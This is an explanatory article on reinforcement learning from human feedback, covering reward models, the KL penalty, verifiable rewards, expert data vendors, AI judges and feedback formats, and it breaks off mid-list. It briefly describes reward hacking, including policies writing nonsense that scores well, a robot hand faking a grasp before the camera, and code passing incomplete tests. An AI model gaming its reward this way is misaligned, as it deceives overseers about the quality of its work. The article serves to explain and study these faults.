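# The future of reinforcement learning from human feedback: better feedback and better reward models

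## How RLHF works and which parts are being changed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people judge good. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It is first trained on an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, which makes it good at continuing documents, but a likely continuation is often a bad answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" after only this first training. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. A model that has also gone through RLHF and the other stages of post-training (everything developers do after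 the first training) gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

People can often recognise a good answer even though nobody can write down a formula for one, and RLHF builds on that ability. The developer training a language model pays evaluators, often through a data vendor that recruits them, to compare the model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This last step is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The system's rule for choosing what to do is called its policy, and in RLHF the policy is the language model.

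Suppose a developer wants to improve an assistant that answers health questions. A user writes that a headache has lasted three days and ibuprofen isn't helping. Response A asks about fever, a stiff neck and how suddenly the pain began, explains why a person shouldn't keep taking ibuprofen day after day, and lists the signs that mean the user should see a doctor today. Response B is a neatly formatted list of eleven possible causes, from dehydration to a brain tumour. Most clinicians would probably pick A, but no program can check that A is better the way it can check a sum. The developer has to get that judgment from people or from a substitute for them.

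### The classic procedure

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which applied it to Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. The researchers hid the game's score or the task's reward from the agent and ran three processes at the same time. A person watched pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and judged which was better, or marked them as equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network, called the reward model, was trained on all the comparisons so far to predict reward. As the agent acted, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of this predicted reward.

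This was practical because it took little human time. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and the experiments with real people used between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour for which a reward seems hard to write by hand.

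In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, and called the result InstructGPT. Their recipe has three steps, and most later recipes are based on it.

1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the developer trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). This used about 13,000 prompts.
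2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the developer fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher.

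A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Ranking several responses at once is an efficient way to collect these pairs, since a ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together instead.

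The last two steps have advantages over simply paying for more example answers. Imitation teaches the language model to reproduce particular text, token by token, while RLHF works on whole responses, as Lambert points out. RLHF also gives the model examples of what to avoid, and people can often judge work that they couldn't have produced themselves.

Ouyang and colleagues report that evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), to the GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the roughly 40 contractors who trained it. This suggests that the model had not merely learned the trainers' tastes, but the evidence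 is limited because both groups came from the same vendors. The team wrote that it had fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers, and made no claim about human values in general.

### From comparisons to a score

Evaluators supply choices, while reinforcement learning needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of each response is e raised to the power of a score r, a line of algebra turns this into

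P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the health developer's reward model gives response A a score of 1.9 and response B a score of 0.8. The gap is 1.1, so the model predicts that an evaluator would choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1)) ≈ 1 / 1.33 ≈ 0.75, or 75%. A gap of zero would give 50%, and a gap of 2.2 would give about 90%.

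Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. Suppose the model gave A a probability of 0.75. If the evaluator picks A, the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If the evaluator picks B, the loss is −log 0.25, or about 1.39, and the training step changes the two scores much more, moving them towards each other. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, called a scalar reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used one with only 6 billion parameters because it saved computation and because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

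This formula's predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. That is why the InstructGPT team could shift its scores until the example answers written by its contractors averaged zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who will win. A score of 1.9 for a health answer therefore means only that it ranked above answers with lower scores, and all of these answers, including the one that scored 1.9, might be dangerous.

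The formula also idealises evaluators. It implies that they almost never err when the gap between two answers is wide, whereas real people misclick and lose concentration even on obvious choices. Christiano's team allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given choice was random. Disagreement between evaluators is a bigger problem. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, the models predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The reward model thus matched a contractor's choice about as often as another contractor would have, so more data of the same kind could not have raised that figure much.

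### The training objective and its penalty

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over prompts x and the responses y that π, the model in training, writes to them. The second term penalizes π for drifting from π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

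Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To estimate it, researchers sample many responses from the new model, divide each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model produces more responses that the old one would hardly ever have produced.

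This example of the tradeoff uses invented numbers. Suppose the health assistant has become 20 times as likely to write a certain careful answer, which has a reward of 2.0. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.7. A stranger answer, stuffed with warnings, has a reward of 2.4, but the model has become 3,000 times as likely to write it. The logarithm of 3,000 is about 8, so the penalty is 0.8 and the net reward is only 1.6. With β at 0.02, the strange answer has the higher net reward, 2.24 compared with 1.94 for the careful one.

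The reward model has learned from responses that resemble the starting model's, so its predictions about very different text are little better than guesses. Language models trained without the KL penalty often end up writing nonsense that scores well. This is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without a rise in the quality it was meant to measure. A milder form, overoptimisation, occurs when training continues past the point where true quality begins to fall while the predicted reward still climbs. The KL penalty slows both, but it penalises good and bad departures from the starting model at the same rate.

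It also didn't stop InstructGPT from losing ground on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage.

Best-of-n selection is another common way to use a reward. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The language model stays unchanged, so this is an easy way to find out what a reward model favours before training on it, but each answer takes n times as much compute to generate.

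Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. It then updates the model to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The group's average replaces the extra network that PPO normally trains to estimate the expected reward, which saves memory and computation.

Developers can also do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Lambert says it made preference training feasible for groups outside the big companies, but he judges that full reinforcement learning has continued to give better results where performance matters most.

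### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the developer doesn't need to predict human judgment because an automatic check can supply the reward. This is called a verifiable reward, and it can depend on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether code passes its test suite. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the appeal of these rewards to their low cost and low noise. The check returns a clear pass or fail and needs no evaluator, so a developer can run it on as many attempts as computing power allows. It also stays more reliable under heavy training than a learned reward does, because the right answer to an equation doesn't change when the model starts writing in an odd style. However, test suites can be incomplete, and a model can learn to pass the tests without solving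 the problem.

The Allen Institute for AI introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024 with its open model Tülu 3. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 was trained on about a million instruction examples, then about a million preference pairs, and finally only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, reversed these proportions, with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems continuing until its scores stopped improving. That training still took only about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for the original training of the underlying model. Reinforcement learning's share of training has grown since. In 2026, several developers use extensive reinforcement learning to train specialist models in different domains, then teach a single final model to match them all. Kimi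 K3 uses nine specialists.

RLHF no longer dominates post-training as it did when ChatGPT appeared, but it is still used. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used both reasoning problems with checkable answers and general reward models trained on preferences. The reward models were included because most of what people ask an assistant has no reference answer to check against.

The health developer could test the assistant on medical exam questions, which have known correct answers. That would reward medical knowledge, but it would not help the user with the headache, whose question depends on what to ask first, how much to alarm someone and when to say "see a doctor today". Liu and colleagues identify a further weakness, even in mathematics, which is that many checks give only one result at the end of a long chain of reasoning and don't show which step went wrong. Learned reward models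 can score intermediate steps and questions that have no reference answer, but they are sometimes wrong.

Some reward methods now fall between a bare score and an automatic check. Generative reward models write out an assessment before giving a verdict. Rubrics are lists of written criteria that a judge model, a language model prompted to grade, uses to mark each response. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, argue that a single number hides why one response beat another and that written criteria let people inspect the reasons. Most of the methods they survey change only the source of the reward and keep the rest of the training process, including the KL penalty.

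### What was wrong with RLHF in 2023, and what has changed since

Just before this shift, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) catalogued the method's problems in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They sorted the problems by whether they arise from collecting the feedback, fitting the reward model, training the policy, or training the reward model and the policy together. They called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF.

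The catalogue has aged in places, but its division by steps still sorts the newer work well.

| Step | Problem in the 2023 catalogue | Label | Later work aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Choosing evaluators and getting careful work from them is difficult | Tractable | Recruiting specialists, measuring evaluator quality |
| Feedback | People can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | AI assistance for evaluators |
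| Feedback | Quick judgments carry little information, and rich ones cost more | Fundamental | Corrections, comments, signals from users |
| Reward model | One reward function can't represent a diverse society | Fundamental | Reward models that keep disagreement visible |
| Reward model | Correct labels can still yield a poor proxy | Fundamental | Generative reward models, rubrics |
| Reward model | Testing is expensive and indirect | Tractable | Benchmarks for reward models |
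| Reward model and policy together | The policy moves to where the reward model is inaccurate | Tractable | Fresh labels on current responses, limits on optimisation |

On the feedback side, Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Evaluators saw only a flat image, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp it. The health assistant could fail in the same way by giving a fluent, confident answer that looks right to anyone who doesn't know the drug in question.

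They also show that choices discard information about how much better one option is than another. For example, evaluators might always rate an option of type A as 1. An option of type B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. B's average rating is 4, yet A wins 60% of direct comparisons, so a reward model fitted to those choices ranks A higher. An answer that catches a rare drug interaction could be ranked too low for the same reason, because most evaluators would miss the interaction.

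The catalogue lists reward hacking as a problem with the reward model, although developers usually notice it only while training the policy. A better optimiser won't help if the reward is wrong, and may well make matters worse by finding the errors sooner. The policy step also has faults even when the reward is accurate. For example, reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's responses, and a model can behave well on its training prompts but badly on the different ones that users send.

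The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems has held up less well. In mathematics and code, verifiable rewards avoid the problem of human judgment by removing both the human evaluator and the learned reward, so the training is no longer RLHF as Casper and colleagues define it. In that respect, they were right that a full solution would require going outside RLHF. Nobody has found a similar solution for open-ended work. A rubric or an AI assistant can make a person's judgment more careful and easier to inspect, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer to the headache question.

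The last row of the table describes a loop in which the policy changes, its new responses look less like the ones evaluators compared, and the reward model makes larger errors on the responses that training is exploring. Christiano and colleagues saw this in 2017 and found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The usual remedy is still to collect new preference pairs on the current policy's responses, known as on-policy data, and refit the reward model. Each round takes more of the evaluators' time, and good evaluators for health questions are scarce and expensive.

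## Who gives the feedback

The health developer can get judgments from general crowdworkers, from paid professionals such as doctors, or from a judge model. Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, and they can tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, but most of them don't know whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a fourth day. Doctors know, but they charge more and have limited time. A judge model grades a response in seconds for a small fraction of the price. However, if the judge and the model in training learned from similar data, they may have the same gaps, and the judge may approve the mistakes that the developer needs to find.

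Feedback from doctors costs much more than simple labelling, which pays workers only $12 to $25 an hour. Suppose the developer wants 10,000 comparisons and a doctor needs six minutes for each, which makes 1,000 hours. Mercor, one of the largest data vendors, advertises $110 to $250 an hour to doctors, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. At $150 an hour, the doctors would earn $150,000. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills. With Mercor's share included, the developer would pay about $230,000, or $23 per comparison.

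### From crowdworkers to professionals

For two decades, the best-known crowd was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people did small paid tasks such as tagging images or transcribing audio. The service once connected more than 500,000 workers with such tasks, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026 and then set 30 September as its last day. By then, AI developers tended to use vendors that vet their evaluators, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* explains. A 2023 study had also found that many crowdworkers were using language models themselves, which made the crowd a less reliable source of human judgment.

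*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a report for The Verge and New York magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. It traces the move to hiring professionals to worries in early 2025 that AI progress was levelling off. Training on general ratings had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Coding was the exception because code can be checked automatically. For other fields, AI companies began paying professionals to write down in detail what good work looks like.

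Vendors advertise their evaluators' credentials. Mercor says it has about 30,000 professionals working each week, and Scale AI says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. Surge AI says its evaluators include Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians.

*This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold from February 2026, follows one such person, Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works with Mercor. Chiao asks the model about situations from her own practice, sometimes as a worried parent would and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. She checks each response for anything misleading, alarmist or unsafe, and writes a better version if she finds it. Mercor's experts also grade responses against criteria they drew up with others in their field. Other evaluators write ideal answers, explain each step that led to an ideal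 answer, or write prompts designed to make the model fail. Comparing two responses is now only a small part of what vendors sell.

The business has grown quickly. Dimitri Zabelin, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Gold that the market was worth at least $17 billion. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, put the company's annualised revenue at $2 billion in mid-2026, double the figure four months earlier. Most of this gross revenue goes to contractors. Mercor claims to pay them more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. That would be roughly 73% of the revenue, slightly above the share Bloomberg reported. The figures are therefore compatible, but nearly all of them come from the company.

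Pay varies widely around the average. Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers generally, though Dagens PS notes that Mercor compiled the second figure from job sites. But Mercor also ran a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025 it ended that project and invited them to do the same job for $16. So a developer that hires a vendor known for its experts still has to ask who will do the particular task.

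Selection is just as hard to judge from outside. According to the Turkish news site Bianet, Mercor interviews applicants with an AI avatar and claims to accept only 1–2% of them. That rate partly reflects how many people apply. Automated interviews cost Mercor almost nothing, so it has good reason to attract more applicants than it needs, and it pays several hundred dollars for referrals. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that the people Mercor accepts judge medical answers well.

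### Deadlines, cancellations and label quality

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke to about Mercor said that demands rose while time limits and pay fell as a project went on. One retail expert had to invent requests that a model couldn't handle. Her target time per task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the software that monitored her computer and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written and had it make the text sound more human.

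Vendors forbid this because they sell verified human expertise. A developer that unknowingly buys such work pays expert rates for chatbot output. It also loses the independence that was the main reason for hiring a person, because the prompts will reflect the weaknesses that language models can identify in themselves. Her case shows that monitoring software can miss the practice, but neither her case nor interviews can establish how common it is.

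Time pressure distorts the records too. A television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris turned off the time tracker while he read instructions, and he kept working unpaid after he passed the target time. A vendor that sets its next deadline from logged hours would underestimate how long careful work takes. Another contractor told Bianet that her project withheld pay for tasks that ran over the limit. Guidelines kept changing, and team leaders rarely answered questions about them. Evaluators then have to guess what a criterion means, and their guesses will differ.

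Some of the instability starts with the AI developers. For example, a developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which recruits chemists. Work stops after the first batch while the developer trains on it and checks the effect. The next order may have different instructions that make each task slower. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts pay or pushes people to hurry. Or the developer may now want only organic chemists, and the rest lose their work overnight. Outside events can also interrupt work, as when Meta indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026.

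Mercor told Dzieza that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Workers have filed class actions against Mercor and Surge AI over this arrangement, and Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassifying workers as contractors and not paying them for waiting time.

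When work is suddenly cancelled, the health developer loses experienced doctors. Those who have spent a month learning how to weigh reassurance against caution are more useful than new recruits. Nobody in this reporting measured error rates before and after a deadline was shortened, though a developer could do so cheaply by mixing in answers whose quality it already knows.

### Labels from AI

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made AI feedback a training method in its own right with *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and used it in two stages. First, a language model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Then the trained model wrote pairs of answers, and a language model chose the one that better followed a principle. The team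 combined these preference pairs for harmlessness with human preference pairs for helpfulness, fitted a reward model and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) means training on a language model's preferences in place of people's. For the health assistant, a principle might be "choose the answer that makes clearer when the user should see a doctor". The judge model would read this principle along with answers A and B and output a choice. People still decide what the principle says, but the judge can now use that one sentence to produce a million labels, so bad wording can make all of them worse.

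Judge models today get far more guidance than one sentence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build open reward models, gave its judge models the same guideline as its human evaluators, except for the passages on using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those on web search. Each request also described the task, including how objective and how controversial it was and what a good answer needed, and included up to eight labelled comparisons before the new one. These examples convey some of the evaluators' judgment that is hard to put into rules.

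A judge model can grade the same response differently on two occasions. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) addresses this by choosing how to divide a fixed number of queries among the items being graded. Its method repeatedly re-grades whichever item has the most uncertain average score, to keep the largest error in the batch as small as possible. Repeated grading reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for long, neat lists.

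### Deciding which items people should see

Judge models handle easy comparisons well, so a developer can save its human evaluators for the hard ones. This is called routing, and the difficulty is finding the hard comparisons without paying people to look at all of them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to find them.

1. A general language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair.
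2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels. For each pair it then subtracts the score of the labelled loser from the score of the labelled winner, and it sorts the pairs by the result.
3. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern of the other labels, so it is probably right. A gap near or below zero suggests a hard case or a mistake. The method reverses the most negative labels automatically and sends the pairs just above them to people.
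4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times to give it more weight, and on the AI labels with the largest gaps. The cycle then starts again.

Suppose GPT-4o had labelled the list of headache causes, answer B, as the winner. The reward model from earlier scores B at 0.8 and the careful answer at 1.9. The gap is therefore −1.1, which puts the pair near the bottom of the sorted list, where a doctor may see it.

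Xu and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons of assistant responses, and on TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones 74.7% of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. When people labelled only 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, the reward models reached 89.6% and 88.0% accuracy on held-out pairs. On HH-RLHF, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair. Without human labels, accuracy stayed at about 75% through further cycles.

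The team also used each set of labels to train a language model with direct preference optimisation and compared its answers with those of the starting model. The percentages show how often the trained model won.

| Labels used in training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
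| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think the mixture beat all-human labels because their method leaves doubtful pairs out when it trains the reward model. The margin is only two or three points, and another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, picked the winners. Gains will probably be smaller elsewhere, because the labels in this test must have been unusually consistent. The reward model matched held-out labels 90% of the time, which would be impossible if evaluators agreed with one another only 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did.

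If the results did carry over, the health developer would need doctors for about 600 of its 10,000 comparisons and would pay roughly $14,000 instead of $230,000. But the search finds labels that clash with the overall pattern. If GPT-4o consistently preferred tidy lists, the reward model would learn that preference, and the wrong labels would rank at the top with large positive gaps. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the top, but that sample is less than 0.1% of the data. A developer in medicine would want to check many more labels.

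*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) found that a simpler method, asking the judge how sure it is and sending people the doubtful cases, works badly. The judge, a recent OpenAI model, had to predict the rolls of 500 weighted three-sided dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, but only 15 when the description gave the weighting almost exactly and the judge's predictions were nearly perfect.

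Lail's alternative separates two reasons for doubt about an item. Experts may disagree about it, in which case more labels only confirm the split, or the judge may lack information about what experts think, in which case more labels help. The method treats the judge's prediction as a small number of expert labels and adds the real ones. For example, if the judge predicts that 70% of doctors would choose answer A, and its past record justifies counting that prediction as five labels, it contributes 3.5 votes for A and 1.5 for B. If two of five doctors then choose A and three choose B, A has 5.5 of 10 votes, and the estimate falls to 55%. Another doctor's label is still worth collecting because ten votes are few, but it wouldn't be if the 55% came from 200 votes.

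On 3,113 language puzzles, each labelled by 100 people, sending people the tenth of items that ranked highest on this measure removed 83% more error than choosing items by overall uncertainty. However, picking the items with the fewest labels worked about as well, because the judge was about equally unreliable on all the puzzles. Lail concedes that the full method still needs a test on data where the judge is much more reliable on some subjects than others. Until that test is done, developers have little reason to use anything more complicated than counting labels.

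### Will human labels stay necessary?

In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Foody argues that as models improve, "the demand for specialized, domain-specific knowledge compounds". He told Fast Company that AI developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, and he expects most jobs in ten years to consist largely of training AI agents. Investors seem to agree. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that they valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, double the figure of a year earlier.

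Foody sells this labour, and the people who supply it often see the demand run out. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four tasks a week that the model couldn't do. By late 2025 he was lucky to manage one, because the model found the right papers on any obscure language he tried. When the project ended, he went five months without work. Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems that he expects to remain beyond AI for two years and sees ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Arno Solin, a professor of machine learning at Aalto University, says he wouldn't recommend data labelling as a future career.

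In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that human judgment limits what a system can learn, because evaluators can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognize. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, measured in the world, with people helping to set the goals.

Mercor's growth doesn't refute them, because much of what it sells is material for automatic grading and simulated workplaces. Spending on experts can rise while the number of human preference labels falls. The linguist's experience and Foody's order book are also compatible if developers get what they need from one specialism and then move to the next. Routing also suggests a shift towards fewer labels per task, from people who know more.

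Learning from consequences suits coding better than it suits the headache question. Training would require finding out, days later, which users had meningitis, and the evidence of bad advice would come from people who had come to harm. For that kind of question, a doctor's judgment beforehand is still the safer source of feedback, whether the doctor labels answers or writes principles for a judge model to apply.

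## What evaluators are asked and which responses they see

A doctor may spend six minutes reading two answers about a headache and form a detailed opinion of both. If the developer asks only which is better, it records one bit of information from that opinion. The developer can get more useful data for the same money by asking for more than a choice, or by showing the doctor pairs whose labels will improve the reward model more.

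| Form of feedback | What a doctor might say about the headache answers | What the reward model can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A is better | Which answer should score higher | Hides the reason and the size of the difference |
| Strength of preference | A is better, by $5 worth | How far apart the scores should be | People use scales differently |
| Ratings | B gets 4 for accuracy and 2 for usefulness | A score for each attribute | One doctor's 4 is another's 3 |
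| Marked passages | "Brain tumour" is needlessly alarming here | Where the fault lies | An omission has no passage to mark |
| Written critique | B never asks about fever or a stiff neck | Reasons, once a model has turned them into labels | Writing takes time, and the conversion adds errors |
| Correction | A rewritten B | What a better version looks like | It takes the most work, and editors may follow their own taste |

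Each kind of label needs its own loss. Liu and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry loss for choices between responses, a classifier's loss for yes-or-no labels on single responses, and squared error for numerical ratings. If a doctor rates the usefulness of response B at 2 and the model predicts 3.5, the squared error is 2.25.

### Strength of preference and ratings

Suppose the developer is choosing between two versions of its assistant. One corrects a dangerous statement about ibuprofen, and the other improves the wording of two harmless answers. If we count choices, the second version wins by two to one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar case to introduce a proof that no training method that uses only choices can always find the version the developer would prefer. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of a difference from how often people choose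 each side. But nearly everyone would pick an answer without a spelling mistake over one with it, and the same is true of dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equal. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

To fix this, they ask how much the evaluator would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse response with the better one. They divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that generous and stingy evaluators count equally. They then train the reward model so that the difference between its scores for the two responses matches the scaled amount. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments and said that each took about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. That would add about $2 to the health developer's $23 cost per comparison.

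On held-out pairs, the squared error in predicting these amounts was 56% smaller for the model trained on amounts than for the one trained on choices. Some advantage was inevitable, since only the first model had trained on amounts, but Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The payments were hypothetical. One of their examples of a strong preference, 6.34 on the adjusted scale, was for a normal answer over the text "#NAME?", which looks like a spreadsheet error. Such scales give the most weight to the most extreme pairs, so a few broken responses can influence training more than many subtle medical mistakes.

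Evaluators who give ratings score each response separately, so they can show that both are bad, which they can't do by choosing between them. For years nobody could say whether ratings or choices trained better reward models, because public datasets had one or the other. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added choices, with written justifications, to responses that already had ratings, and then combined the two methods of training. The resulting reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and ranked first of more than 140 in October 2024. The two formats seem to work well together, though collecting both costs more than collecting one.

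### Marked passages, critiques and corrections

A low rating for a thousand-word answer doesn't show which sentences caused it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people mark the passages they liked and disliked and say why. The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite and the version just before it formed a preference pair. An answer with three disliked passages yields three pairs, and the two texts in each pair differ in only one place, so length or formatting elsewhere in the answer can't explain the label. They report better results than with ordinary choices between two answers or with complete rewrites. The method depends on the model's rewrites being improvements, because nobody compares the two versions afterwards.

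The largest public test of written feedback comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries through two vendors, and required relevant degrees or work experience for science and coding tasks. Each person read two responses to a prompt and wrote 2–10 sentences on each, starting with a fixed phrase that rated its helpfulness from "not" to "perfectly". Three to five people did each task. The team kept the three critiques that agreed most about helpfulness, and dropped the task if even those differed widely. The remaining critiques covered 81,642 responses and averaged 438 characters, or about 75 words.

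Written critiques are expensive when the evaluators are doctors. If a 75-word critique takes three minutes to write, adding two critiques to a six-minute comparison doubles the time to twelve minutes and the cost from $23 to $46. With three doctors per pair, each pair costs $138, and 10,000 pairs would cost about $1.4 million.

A separate group of people edited responses to follow the critiques, producing 14,461 usable corrections. The team left out responses that most critics had called perfect, because they needed no edits, and those most had called unhelpful, because they needed a new answer. Many early editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they disliked. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors were saving effort, since deleting text is easier than writing it.

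A model trained to imitate the corrections had a different problem. It returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the critiques identified clear faults. Human editors had kept most of the original words, so the model could predict most tokens correctly by copying. To fix this, the team trained a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged text, then used its scores for reinforcement learning.

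NVIDIA used the data to train one model that writes critiques and another that applies them. Adding both models to Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain within the margin of error. A larger version wrote eight drafts and about 16 useful critiques of each, and scored 91.0. Choosing the best of 16 ordinary drafts, which needed about as much computation, scored 88.5. An editing model trained without critiques did better on an easy benchmark but scored only 84.5 on Arena Hard, below the unedited answers. In a small human check, evaluators found the edited answers better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21.

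### Turning critiques into yes-or-no labels

A written critique can't serve as a training target until it is converted into a label. In a follow-up, *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) broke the HelpSteer3 critiques down into principles that a response either satisfies or doesn't, such as "clarity: yes" or "accuracy of information: no". They call this four-step method reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback.

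1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads each critique, lists the principles it touches on and quotes the supporting words. Without the quotations, it often made principles up.
2. A program discards any principle whose quotation doesn't roughly match the critique, along with general verdicts on helpfulness and anything marked as partly satisfied.
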